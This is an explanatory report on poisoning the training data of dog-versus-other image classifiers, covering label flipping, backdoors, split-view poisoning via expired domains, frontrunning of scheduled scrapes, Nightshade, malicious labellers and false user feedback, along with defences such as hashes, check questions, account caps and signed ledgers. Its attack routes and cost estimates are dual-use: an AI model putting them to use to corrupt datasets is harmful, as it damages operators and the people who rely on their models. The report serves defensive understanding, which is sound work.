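# Data poisoning of image classifiers through unlabelled and mislabelled training images, and its effect on accuracy over time

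## What is a dog-versus-other classifier, and what does it mean to poison one?

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into classes. A dog-versus-other classifier has two classes, "dog" and "other". It gives each image a score for "dog", then classifies it as "dog" if the score is above a threshold and "other" if it is below. The program learns what a dog looks like from a training set, a collection of labelled example images, rather than from rules written by a person. Anyone who can add images to the training set or change its labels can therefore change what the classifier does. Changing a classifier in this way is called data poisoning.

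### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel, so a picture of 800 by 600 pixels is 1.44 million numbers. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get a score. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), works this through for a toy picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The "dog" weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is 437.9.

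Raw pixels are a poor basis for this sum because they all change when the camera moves, even if the dog doesn't. Modern classifiers therefore use a neural network, whose layers first turn the pixels into features, a much shorter list of numbers that depend more on shapes and textures than on exact pixel values. Only the last layer computes a weighted sum like the one above. A fixed formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then converts the score s into a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. A score of 2.2 becomes 0.90, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so the classifier answers "dog". The operator can change the threshold. Raising it makes the classifier mistake fewer cats for dogs but miss more real dogs.

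Training is the search for good weights. The training program runs a labelled image through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the score disagrees with the label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If the model gives a photo a 0.90 chance of being a dog, the loss is 0.11 if the label is "dog" and 2.30 if it is "other". The program averages the loss over many images, adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average, and repeats. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a training run usually takes many epochs. The operators of most classifiers in service also collect new images and train again, and each such cycle is a retraining round.

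Training relies on an image's label whether or not it is correct, and a wrong label pulls harder on the model's weights than a right one. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives the formula for a classifier with a single trainable layer. An image's pull on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to its label. If the model gives a dog image a 0.90 probability of being a dog, the image pulls with a strength of 0.10 when labelled correctly. When labelled "other", it pulls with a strength of 0.90 in the opposite direction, and it takes nine correctly labelled near-copies to cancel it. This suggests why a few wrong labels can be harmless. If one in ten images in a group of similar dogs is labelled "other", the pulls balance at a score of about 0.90, still far above the threshold. Trouble is more likely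 where a dog has few look-alikes in the training set, or where the wrong labels are concentrated on one kind of dog.

After training, the classifier is tested on images that the training program never used, because a score on the training images proves little. Li and colleagues' lecture gives an extreme example, a classifier that stores every training image and copies the label of the nearest one. It always scores perfectly on its own training data. When the data may be poisoned, the operator also needs a trusted test set, meaning images with checked labels that no outside contributor can alter. If the test labels come from the same contributors as the training labels, both sets may contain the same errors, and a model that reproduces those errors will raise its score.

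### Why "other" is an unusual class

Dogs vary a great deal, but they have a look in common. The "other" class contains cats, lorries, plates of soup and whatever else people photograph, so its images have no common look. In their lecture, Li and colleagues list several hard cases for a linear classifier, which relies on a single weighted sum. In two of these cases, the second class is "everything else", so it surrounds the first class or fills the gaps between its parts, and no straight boundary can separate the two. Good features ease this problem, but the "other" images still have no common look.

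A picture is also labelled "dog" only if somebody decides that it shows one, but it can end up in "other" merely because nobody marked it as a dog. An annotator in a hurry may miss a small dog in the background, or a default rule may file a batch of unlabelled photos under "other". Such errors are one-way mislabelling, because they move pictures from "dog" to "other" and hardly ever back.

Dogs in the "other" folder are also easy to overlook. A lorry stands out in a folder of dogs, but nothing looks badly out of place in a folder meant to contain everything else. The "other" folder is typically larger, and people have less reason to browse it, so it is the natural place for someone to hide dogs in the training data.

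### Ways to poison, and reasons to

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples, which for a dog-versus-other classifier are images.

Label flipping changes the labels of existing images but not the images themselves, so the attacker needs write access to those labels. *GShield* (2025), a paper on poisoning where many parties train one model together, gives the example of a fish labelled as a dog. Adding new mislabelled images requires less access, and creating a user account may be enough. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) let their attacker add points but not modify old ones, because systems take in new data all the time, while changing stored data would require breaking into the system. An attacker can also add unlabelled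 images and leave the labelling to the operator. The label then comes from a default rule, a person, or the model itself, which guesses a pseudo-label and trains on it. NIST's survey includes attacks that use pseudo-labelling, in which a small fraction of poisoned unlabelled images changes the model's answer for chosen test images.

NIST's definition assumes an adversary. But a mislabelled image has the same effect on the weights whether someone mislabelled it deliberately or by accident, so studies of accidental label errors are also relevant evidence. Deliberate and accidental errors differ in which images get the wrong labels. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* that researchers have many good methods for handling random label noise, but an adversary can choose flips that exploit the way the learning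 algorithm works.

Attackers also have different goals. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to lower overall accuracy until the classifier is useless. Steinhardt and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack, which knocks a website offline. Targeted poisoning is meant to make the classifier wrong about particular images or one kind of image, such as one breed. A backdoor is a planted rule that makes the classifier err only when an image carries a chosen mark, such as a sticker that makes it label any dog "other".

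The first of these is far easier to detect from overall accuracy than the other two. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested label flipping and backdoors on small grey images of digits and clothes, using three simple types of classifier. When they gave 20% of the digit images random wrong labels, the accuracy of one linear model fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. For the backdoor, they stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into the corner of 5 to 20% of the training images and relabelled those images as one fixed class. The classifiers then assigned 97 to 100% of stamped test images to that class, while their accuracy on unstamped images never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points.

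Targeted poisoning can be even harder to notice. Koh and Liang trained a dog-versus-fish classifier that got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of those 591 images, they altered one of the 1,800 training images too slightly for a person to see, and this flipped the classifier's answer for 57% of them. Altering ten training images per target flipped the answer for all but one. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes a similar experiment in which one crafted dog picture was enough to flip the answer for each of ten target fish images, while accuracy on the validation images stayed at 82%.

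The rest of this report is mainly about indiscriminate poisoning. It discusses the other aims where they are relevant, especially when an attacker concentrates on one kind of dog.

### Accuracy, dog recall and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the fraction of all images that the classifier gets right. Dog recall is the fraction of real dogs that it calls "dog". Balanced accuracy is the average of dog recall and the accuracy on everything else. Khan and Abusaqer report it as macro-recall.

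In a hypothetical example, a test set has 100 images, 20 of them dogs, and one-way mislabelling has trained the model to classify many dogs as "other".

| | Dogs right (of 20) | Others right (of 80) | Accuracy | Dog recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 15 | 76 | 91% | 75% | 85% |
| Poisoned model | 5 | 79 | 84% | 25% | 62% |
| Model that always answers "other" | 0 | 80 | 80% | 0% | 50% |

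Accuracy drops by 7 points, which an operator might attribute to a bad batch of photos, but the model now misses two thirds of the dogs it used to find. Part of the damage looks like an improvement, because a model that seldom predicts "dog" raises fewer false alarms. The rarer dogs are in the data, the less accuracy reflects the damage. In the extreme case given in Google's guide to these measures, one class makes up 1% of the data, and a model that never predicts it is 99% accurate but useless. All these figures hold for one fixed threshold, so a comparison between a clean and a poisoned model has to use the same threshold or state how it changed.

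### Dogfish

Much of the evidence on real dog pictures comes from Dogfish, a public test case that Koh and Liang extracted from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has 900 training images and 300 test images each of dogs and fish. Researchers rarely train a whole network on it. Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of Inception v3, a network already trained on other data. The layers below turn each photo into a list of 2,048 features, and the classifier is a weighted sum of those features.

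On clean data the task is close to solved. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports an error of 1.3%, or 8 wrong answers out of 600, for a linear support vector machine, a standard method for placing a straight boundary between two classes. Koh and Liang's model made 9 errors. A later study of linear models, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), lists 0.8%, or 5 errors. The error on clean data therefore depends a little on the training settings, but it depends much more on the features. The 82% accuracy in the *MetaPoison* experiment was also on Dogfish, but with a small six-layer network in place of Inception.

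Some properties of Dogfish limit what we can learn from it about a dog-versus-other classifier. Koh and Liang picked dogs and fish because they contrast starkly, and "fish" is a far more uniform class than "other". The two classes are equal in size, so plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same. The network is frozen, so poison can change only the final weights, not the features. There are also more features (2,048) than training images (1,800), which Koh and colleagues note gives an attacker room to exploit overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit quirks of its training images that do not carry over to new ones.

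### Two ways of counting poison

A statement such as "3% poison" can mean two things. Steinhardt and colleagues and Koh and colleagues start from a clean training set, add poisoned images to it, and give the number added as a percentage of the clean images. Rosenfeld and colleagues and Khan and Abusaqer give poisoned images as a percentage of the whole training set. The second figure is the poison share, and all percentages of poison in later sections are in this form unless the text says otherwise. If r is the ratio of poisoned to clean images, then

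poison share = r / (1 + r).

Dogfish has 1,800 clean images. Poison equal to 30% of the clean data adds 540 images, which make up 23% of the new total of 2,340. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data adds 54 images, or 2.9% of the new total. The gap between the two percentages is negligible for small amounts of poison but grows as more is added.

Flipping labels and adding images are different attacks, even when the poisoned share of the training set is the same. An attacker who flips 180 labels in Dogfish poisons 10% of the set and leaves 1,620 correct examples. An attacker who adds images needs 200 of them to reach 10%, and all 1,800 correct examples remain.

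The poison share can also be small even when much of one class is mislabelled. If a training set of 1,000 images has 200 dogs and 50 of them are relabelled as "other", the poison share is only 5%, but a quarter of the dogs are mislabelled.

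## How do hostile images and labels get into the training data, and how can they be kept out?

The percentages above, like most research, are based on the assumption that the poison is already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point to hundreds of papers that start by assuming an attacker can alter the training data, then study the effects. They asked instead whether an outsider could get poisoned data into the training set at all.

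An attacker may need anything from a free user account to an employee's password, depending on the route into the training data, and the defences differ accordingly.

### Pictures scraped from public websites

A scraper is a program that visits web pages and saves the pictures on them. Few operators have time to label these pictures by hand, so the label usually comes from nearby text, such as a caption or tag, or from the search term that led to the page. The attacker therefore needs to control a page the scraper will visit, including its text. If the operator fills the "other" class by searching for household objects, the attacker may be able to get dog photos into it by captioning them "sofa". If uncaptioned pictures go into "other" by default, the attacker can leave the caption out.

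The most direct defence is to choose source sites carefully. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advises using only authoritative sources as far as possible. For data from the open web, it repeats a suggestion by Carlini and colleagues to trust a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to plant it on many sites. For a dog classifier, though, this rule would exclude many useful pictures, because an owner's snapshot of a pet typically appears in one place, and those snapshots add variety. The guidance recommends that organisations avoid web-crawled data for now if they lack the resources to check it.

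An attacker can also exploit a scraper that visits on a known schedule by posting just before it arrives. The scraper then copies the post even if moderators delete it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning and studied it on Wikipedia, which copies all its articles in a fixed order and publishes the result twice a month. They could predict to within about 30 minutes when most articles would be copied. Using these predictions and records of how quickly editors undo vandalism, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a single copy. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

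The obvious remedy is to wait before training on new data. On English Wikipedia, editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding each copy for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime would cut the share of vandalism that survives from 50% to 10%. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours also helps, because an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place much longer to be sure it was copied. Similarly, an operator who collects dog photos can hold new uploads for a week and train only on those that moderators have left up. But this works only if somebody checks the photos during that week, and a dog in the "other" folder is easy to overlook.

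### Datasets that are lists of links

Many public image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, because storing the pictures would cost the publisher too much or infringe copyright. Each user then downloads the pictures separately. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, which is released as labels and links. The project's download program collected 100,000 pictures, replacing dead links with new ones from a pool of 1.7 million, and checked that each file was complete. Such a check keeps out truncated files and error pages, but it would accept a complete picture that had replaced the one the annotators saw.

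To exploit this, an attacker has to control a web address on the list. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can rent the name and serve any picture at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the annotator and the later user see different pictures. The attacker can't change the labels, but can choose links that already have a useful one. For example, an attacker who wants dogs in the "other" class can search the public list for links labelled "lorry" or "soup", rent any of their domains that have lapsed, and serve pictures of dogs there.

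Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each dataset was open to this attack. They looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres on each of two dates in 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and how many pictures someone could control by spending $1,000 on them, starting with the domains that cost least per picture. The table shows their results for six of the datasets. The last column is their minimum share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

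| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Images buyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | about 190 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | about 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
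| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | about 230,000 |

For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is roughly 41,000 or 75,000 pictures. Older lists of links tend to include more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. An attacker could have controlled 0.1% of COYO-700M for $1,000 on the day it was released, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links and some domains had expired in that time.

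People were also still downloading from these addresses. Carlini and colleagues rented six lapsed domains per dataset, logged the requests and answered them all with a "not found" error. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the links they controlled for that dataset and at least half of its requests to their domains were for those links. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

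These shares are tiny and would probably not matter for indiscriminate poisoning, but they are large enough for targeted poisoning. In a simulation on a private copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, a poison share of 0.00025%, and this changed the trained model's output for a chosen image in 60% of attempts. The share can also grow when somebody builds a smaller dataset from a large one. Judging by the download logs, this is how people mostly use the billion-image lists. For example, if an operator picks 10,000 dog pictures from such a list and 500 of them are on a kennel club's lapsed website, anyone who rents that domain controls 5% of the pictures.

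Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC-3M, they found one match among the domains with more than ten images, and it belonged to a domain name reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022. The team examined a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and none appeared malicious. The study shows that the attack was possible and cheap in 2022 and 2023, but the team found no evidence that anyone had carried it out.

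The fix is to publish a hash of each picture with its link. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit number, and changing a single pixel gives an entirely different number. The publisher computes the hash when the annotators see the picture. The user's download program computes it again and discards any file that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, who then added SHA-256 hashes to six of the datasets: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

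Hashes help only if the downloader checks them. FaceScrub already had hashes, and PubFig had gained them in a later version, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. An operator should hash each picture together with its label, because a hash of the picture alone cannot reveal a changed label. LAION-5B had earlier come with hashes of the link and caption text, which stay the same when somebody swaps the picture. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the study have no hashes at all.

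Strict hash checking also throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC-3M files from 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites often resize and recompress pictures, which changes the hash. A perceptual hash, designed to stay the same after slight changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a different picture with the same perceptual hash.

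Storing the image files avoids the risk that someone will change what a link leads to. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose makers archive the files for this reason, which they can do legally because the images are in the public domain. A small operator can get most of the benefit by downloading the images once, checking the labels against them, and using that copy for all later training. Downloading from the same links again for each retraining round would give attackers another chance to swap the images.

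### Nightshade and poisoning as protest

Some people who put poisoned pictures on the web see themselves as defending their work. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes a tool for artists whose pictures scrapers take without permission. The tool changes the pixels of, say, a dog picture so that people still see a dog, but an image generator trained on it learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of something else, such as a cat. The caption remains correct, so someone checking it finds nothing wrong. Fewer than 100 such pictures corrupted what a generator drew for one word, while corrupting "dog" with plainly mislabelled pictures took 500 to 1,000. These tests were on text-to-image generators, so the counts do not carry over to a dog-versus-other classifier.

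In late 2026, people can still download Nightshade, but its development appears to have slowed. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) lists 1.0.2, a bug fix from April 2024, as the newest version. The university's *Glaze and Nightshade* reports that the sister tool Glaze, which hides an artist's style and is not designed to damage the model, has reached version 2.2. An earlier update to Glaze made it resist a new attack.

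Countermeasures have since improved. In 2025 the University of Cambridge announced LightShed, a program that detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and removed the alteration. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed uses a neural network that learns to output the alteration and suppress the picture underneath. If the measured disorder in that output exceeds a threshold, the program flags the picture as altered and subtracts the reconstructed alteration. A specialised program may not be necessary. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary image-editing models a prompt such as "Denoise the image" and stripped protective alterations in eight case studies. Nightshade was not among the cases, but the method doesn't depend on how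 a particular protection works.

Cleaning every scraped picture in this way can probably neutralise most Nightshade images, but operators who don't know about them will train on them. The two Chicago tools have been downloaded almost nine million times in total, and in August 2026 TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement to spoil training data on purpose. According to the article, specialised systems with narrow datasets and fewer checks are more attractive targets, and a dog classifier would fit that description. Using only pictures whose owners have agreed removes most of the motive for poisoning, and it costs less than repeatedly updating defences against new poisoning tools.

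### Paid and volunteer labellers

A labeller can poison the training data with only a login and a queue of work, without controlling the pictures. Someone who labels 5% of the pictures and marks every dog as "other" mislabels 5% of the dogs. A lazy worker can do the same damage as a malicious one. If four pictures in five show no dog, a worker who clicks "other" every time without looking mislabels every dog but is still right 80% of the time.

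Check questions are pictures with known answers that the operator hides in the queue. If a labeller gets a fraction e of dogs wrong, then k hidden dogs produce at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)^k.

A labeller who flips the label on one dog in ten has an 88% chance of making at least one error on 20 hidden check pictures of dogs. But if the operator draws the 20 check pictures at random from a queue that is one fifth dogs, only about four will show dogs, and the chance falls to 34%. Check pictures for a dog-versus-other classifier should therefore be mostly of dogs, including small and partly obscured ones.

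The operator must also allow for honest mistakes. A careful labeller who misses 2% of dogs has a 33% chance of making at least one error in 20 hidden dogs. Acting only on two or more errors cuts that chance to 6%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a labeller who flips one dog in ten, to 61%. More check questions improve both figures, but the operator then pays for more answers it already has. Labellers who talk to each other can also learn to recognise repeated check pictures, and a labeller who flips only one breed will pass unless that breed is among the checks.

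Giving each picture to several labellers and taking the majority answer works differently, since it corrects labels without identifying anyone. Suppose that a tenth of the labellers are malicious, they call every dog "other", and the rest are always right. With one labeller per picture, 10% of dogs get the wrong label. With three labellers chosen at random, a dog gets the wrong label only if at least two of the three are malicious, and the rate is

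3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If 30% of the labellers are malicious, they will hold a majority in 21.6% of three-person votes, so voting becomes much less effective as the malicious group grows. Voting also relies on the votes being independent. One person with three accounts can supply all three votes on an image if the operator lets labellers choose their own work, and three honest people may all miss the same small dog in the background. Voting also triples the cost of labelling. It is cheaper to get a second opinion only when a label differs from the current model's prediction, but this won't catch a poisoned label that the model has already learned to predict.

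### False feedback from users

Many services let users correct a classifier's labels. If the operator uses these corrections in the next training run, clicking a button marked "this is not a dog" changes an image's label from "dog" to "other". An attacker needs only an account and doesn't have to supply any images. The button appears only on images the classifier has labelled "dog", so every click, honest or not, adds to the "other" class. Unless users can also report dogs the classifier missed, their corrections can only push it towards "other".

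Attackers have used this route against a deployed system. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". They made at least four such large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so the account is first-hand. It does not give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt let more spam through. Although this case concerns email, it resembles the dog example in that there are two classes, users supply labels by pressing a button, and the attacker wants one kind of item misclassified.

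Bursztein recommends three measures against it. The first is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. The second is to run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before release and count how many answers differ. The third is to keep a "golden" set of examples that any new classifier must get right before release. For dogs, this could be part of the trusted test set. The second and third measures leave the false labels in the data but can stop a damaged model from reaching users.

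Bursztein also warns against letting a user's complaint trigger a penalty automatically, and the same advice applies to labels. When a user clicks "this is not a dog", the service can send the picture to a labeller and keep the stored label until the labeller has checked it. An attacker can then waste the labellers' time but can't change labels directly. A service with millions of clicks a day could not review them all, so it would have to review a sample and limit the clicks it accepts from each account.

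### What a limit per account achieves

Suppose a service lets users upload labelled pictures and accepts at most 50 from each account. An attacker who wants to add 5,000 mislabelled pictures then needs 5,000 / 50 = 100 accounts, whereas one would be enough without the cap. If the training set also has 95,000 clean pictures, the mislabelled ones make up 5% of the total.

The difficulty of getting 100 accounts depends on their price. Many services ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message, and sellers offer throwaway numbers for this purpose. The University of Cambridge runs an index that tracks the prices on more than 500 platforms, and *Science* published a study of a year of its data in December 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that a number typically costs less than 30 US cents, and the study's co-author Jon Roozenbeek called the costs "absolutely trivial". At 30 cents each,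 the numbers for 100 accounts would cost $30.

The general formula is

cost = (pictures wanted / cap) × price per account,

so the operator can lower the cap or raise the price. A cap of 5 means 1,000 accounts and $300, but it also turns away most of what an enthusiastic honest contributor has to offer. Stricter identity checks raise the price. Over the year to July 2025 the average was $0.26 in the United States but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. At the Japanese price the 100 accounts cost $493. Even then, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists a shop selling TikTok accounts that had already passed China's real-name check.

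As an alternative to a hard cap, Bursztein suggests giving each further report from the same user less weight. If the first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, 50 reports from one account count as about 4.5. The 100 accounts would then have the weight of about 450 pictures instead of 5,000. To regain the full weight, the attacker would need 5,000 accounts, each used once, which would cost $1,500 at 30 cents per account.

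None of these sums would stop a determined attacker, and Bursztein notes that such limits are a major reason why the black market in accounts exists. A cap works better on groups than on single accounts. If a hundred accounts were opened in the same week from neighbouring internet addresses, and all upload dogs labelled "other", they probably belong together, and the operator can apply the limit of 50 to the whole group. Requiring accounts to be a month old before their pictures count gives the operator time to notice such groups. Grouping fails, however, against a crowd of real people acting together. Bursztein describes how volunteers from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to drag down the rating of CNN's app in the app stores.

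### Insiders and stolen accounts

An employee with write access to the training set can relabel a quarter of the dog images with one command, and so can anyone who steals that employee's password. File hashes are little help if they are stored in the same database, because the attacker can recompute them after changing the labels.

The NSA's guidance sheet deals with this by making changes traceable to a person. It recommends recording every change to the data in a ledger that people can add to but not delete from. Whoever changes the data signs the change with a cryptographic key, so that others can later verify who made it. Permanently resizing or cropping an image creates a new entry and leaves the old one in place. At the start of each training run, the training program verifies the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the operator aborts the run and audits the whole database.

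For a dog-versus-other classifier, the record for one picture could hold:

- the hash of the picture and label together
- the web address or user account that it came from, and the date
- the labeller, or the default rule, that supplied the label
- every later change of label, with the signature of the person who made it

Such a record doesn't prove that a label is right. A picture of a dog that was labelled "other" before the first hash was taken will pass every later check, and a stolen signing key produces valid signatures. The record is most useful after something has gone wrong, because the operator can remove everything that came from one account, website or labeller without having to recognise the bad pictures by eye. The operator should also be able to limit the damage beforehand by giving labellers access only to their own queue and requiring a second person to approve any change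 to more than, say, 100 labels. Filters that inspect the pictures themselves, which a later section covers, also help because they don't depend on signatures.

### Guidance and law

The NSA sheet is voluntary guidance, which CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review. The sheet includes most of the measures above in some form, including hash checks at download, random or delayed snapshots, and controls against insiders. It also recommends holding user feedback to the same security standards as training data, which many services that let users report a wrong label probably do not do. NIST's 2025 taxonomy is also voluntary, and is mainly useful here for giving operators and researchers common names for the attacks.

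The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a Spanish newspaper article from November 2026, summarises the two relevant provisions. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data, and article 10 requires their providers to have rigorous practices for verifying where the data came from and how they collected it. Segre also raises the question of whether artists who poison their pictures could be liable if the resulting model harms a third party.

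Neither duty applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A classifier that sorts holiday photos into "dog" and "other" would almost certainly fall outside both groups, so its operator, under no legal pressure, has to decide how much of this protection is worth the expense.

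## How much accuracy does a given share of wrong labels cost?

The share of wrong labels in a training set is a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. In published experiments, random wrong labels on 40% of the training images have reduced accuracy by as little as 0.2 percentage points and as much as 40. The loss also depends on which wrong labels the images get, how many classes there are and how closely the model fits its training images. Most of the cases below assume that the mislabelled images within a class are random. An attacker who chooses the images can do more harm with fewer of them, as the next section explains.

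### The label-noise formula

Take all the images that look alike to the classifier, and let q be the fraction of them that really show dogs. With unlimited clean data, an ideal classifier learns q and answers "dog" when q is above 1/2. Now suppose that a fraction a of dogs carry the label "other", and a fraction b of everything else carry the label "dog". The fraction of these look-alikes with the label "dog" is then

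(1 − a)q + b(1 − q) = (1 − a − b)q + b,

a step that *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) sets out in its appendix. The classifier never sees q. It learns this second fraction and answers "dog" when that is above 1/2. Solving for q gives the new decision point, which comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*:

q = (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b).

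The formula holds as long as a + b is less than 1, which means an image of a dog is still more likely to be labelled "dog" than an image of something else is.

If the errors are equally frequent in both directions, a = b and the decision point stays at 1/2. With 30% errors each way, a group of look-alike images that is 90% dogs has "dog" on 66% of its labels, and a group that is 20% dogs has it on 38%. Both shares move closer to 1/2 but stay on the same side of it, so the ideal classifier gives the same answers as with clean labels.

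Mislabelling in only one direction does move the decision point, to 1/(2(1 − a)) if b = 0. When a quarter of dogs are labelled "other", the classifier answers "dog" only for images that are at least 67% likely to be dogs. This threshold rises to 83% when 40% of dogs are mislabelled, and to 100% when half are.

The errors don't change the order in which the ideal classifier ranks images, because the fraction it learns still rises steadily with q. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting particles in gamma-ray astronomy, makes the same point, that the only difficulty is finding the right threshold. An operator who knew a and b could correct for the errors by moving the threshold on the noisy score from 1/2 to (1 − a + b)/2, the value Natarajan and colleagues derive. Few operators know a and b, but those with a trusted test set can use it to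 compare several thresholds.

### Adding mislabelled dogs to a balanced training set

Suppose a training set has 5,000 dog images and 5,000 other images, and each image has a single score that measures how dog-like it is. The scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is +1.5 for dogs and −1.5 for the others. The ideal classifier puts its threshold at 0, where the two bell curves cross, and gets 6.7% of each class wrong because the curves overlap a little.

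An attacker then adds m more dogs, picked at random and all labelled "other". Let D be the height of the dogs' curve at some score and O the height of the others' curve. The number of images near that score with the label "dog" is proportional to 5,000 × D, and the number with the label "other" is proportional to 5,000 × O + m × D. The "dog" labels are in the majority only if

D/O > 5,000 / (5,000 − m).

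An image therefore has to be 5,000 / (5,000 − m) times as likely under "dog" as under "other" before the classifier labels it "dog". This is the label-noise formula with a = m/(5,000 + m) and b = 0. For these two curves, D/O at score s equals e^(3s), so the score threshold moves from 0 to ln(5,000 / (5,000 − m)) / 3.

| Mislabelled dogs added | Poison share | Times likelier needed | Score threshold | Missed dogs | Others called "dog" | Balanced accuracy |
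|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 2,500 | 20.0% | 2 | 0.23 | 10.2% | 4.2% | 92.8% |
| 4,000 | 28.6% | 5 | 0.54 | 16.8% | 2.1% | 90.6% |
| 4,500 | 31.0% | 10 | 0.77 | 23.2% | 1.2% | 87.8% |
| 4,900 | 32.9% | 50 | 1.30 | 42.2% | 0.3% | 78.8% |
| 5,000 | 33.3% | no ratio is enough | none | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

The first 2,500 mislabelled dogs lowered balanced accuracy by half a point, and the last 100 lowered it by nearly 29 points. This is because the required ratio depends on 5,000 − m, the lead that correct labels still have among the dogs. Each time the attacker halves this lead, the ratio doubles and the threshold rises by 0.23. The first halving takes 2,500 images, the second 1,250 and the third 625, so each further mislabelled image moves the threshold more.

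Early moves of the threshold also do less harm than later moves of the same size. Few images score near 0, and for every extra dog the classifier misses there, it gets almost one more image of something else right. At 1.30, the threshold is close to the peak of the dogs' curve. A small step there makes the classifier miss three times as many dogs as the same step at 0, and there are hardly any false alarms left to remove. With 5,000 mislabelled dogs, most labels are "other" at every score, so the classifier never answers "dog".

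Dog recall gives an earlier warning than balanced accuracy. With 4,000 dog images added, the classifier misses two and a half times as many dogs as before, but balanced accuracy falls by less than 3 percentage points.

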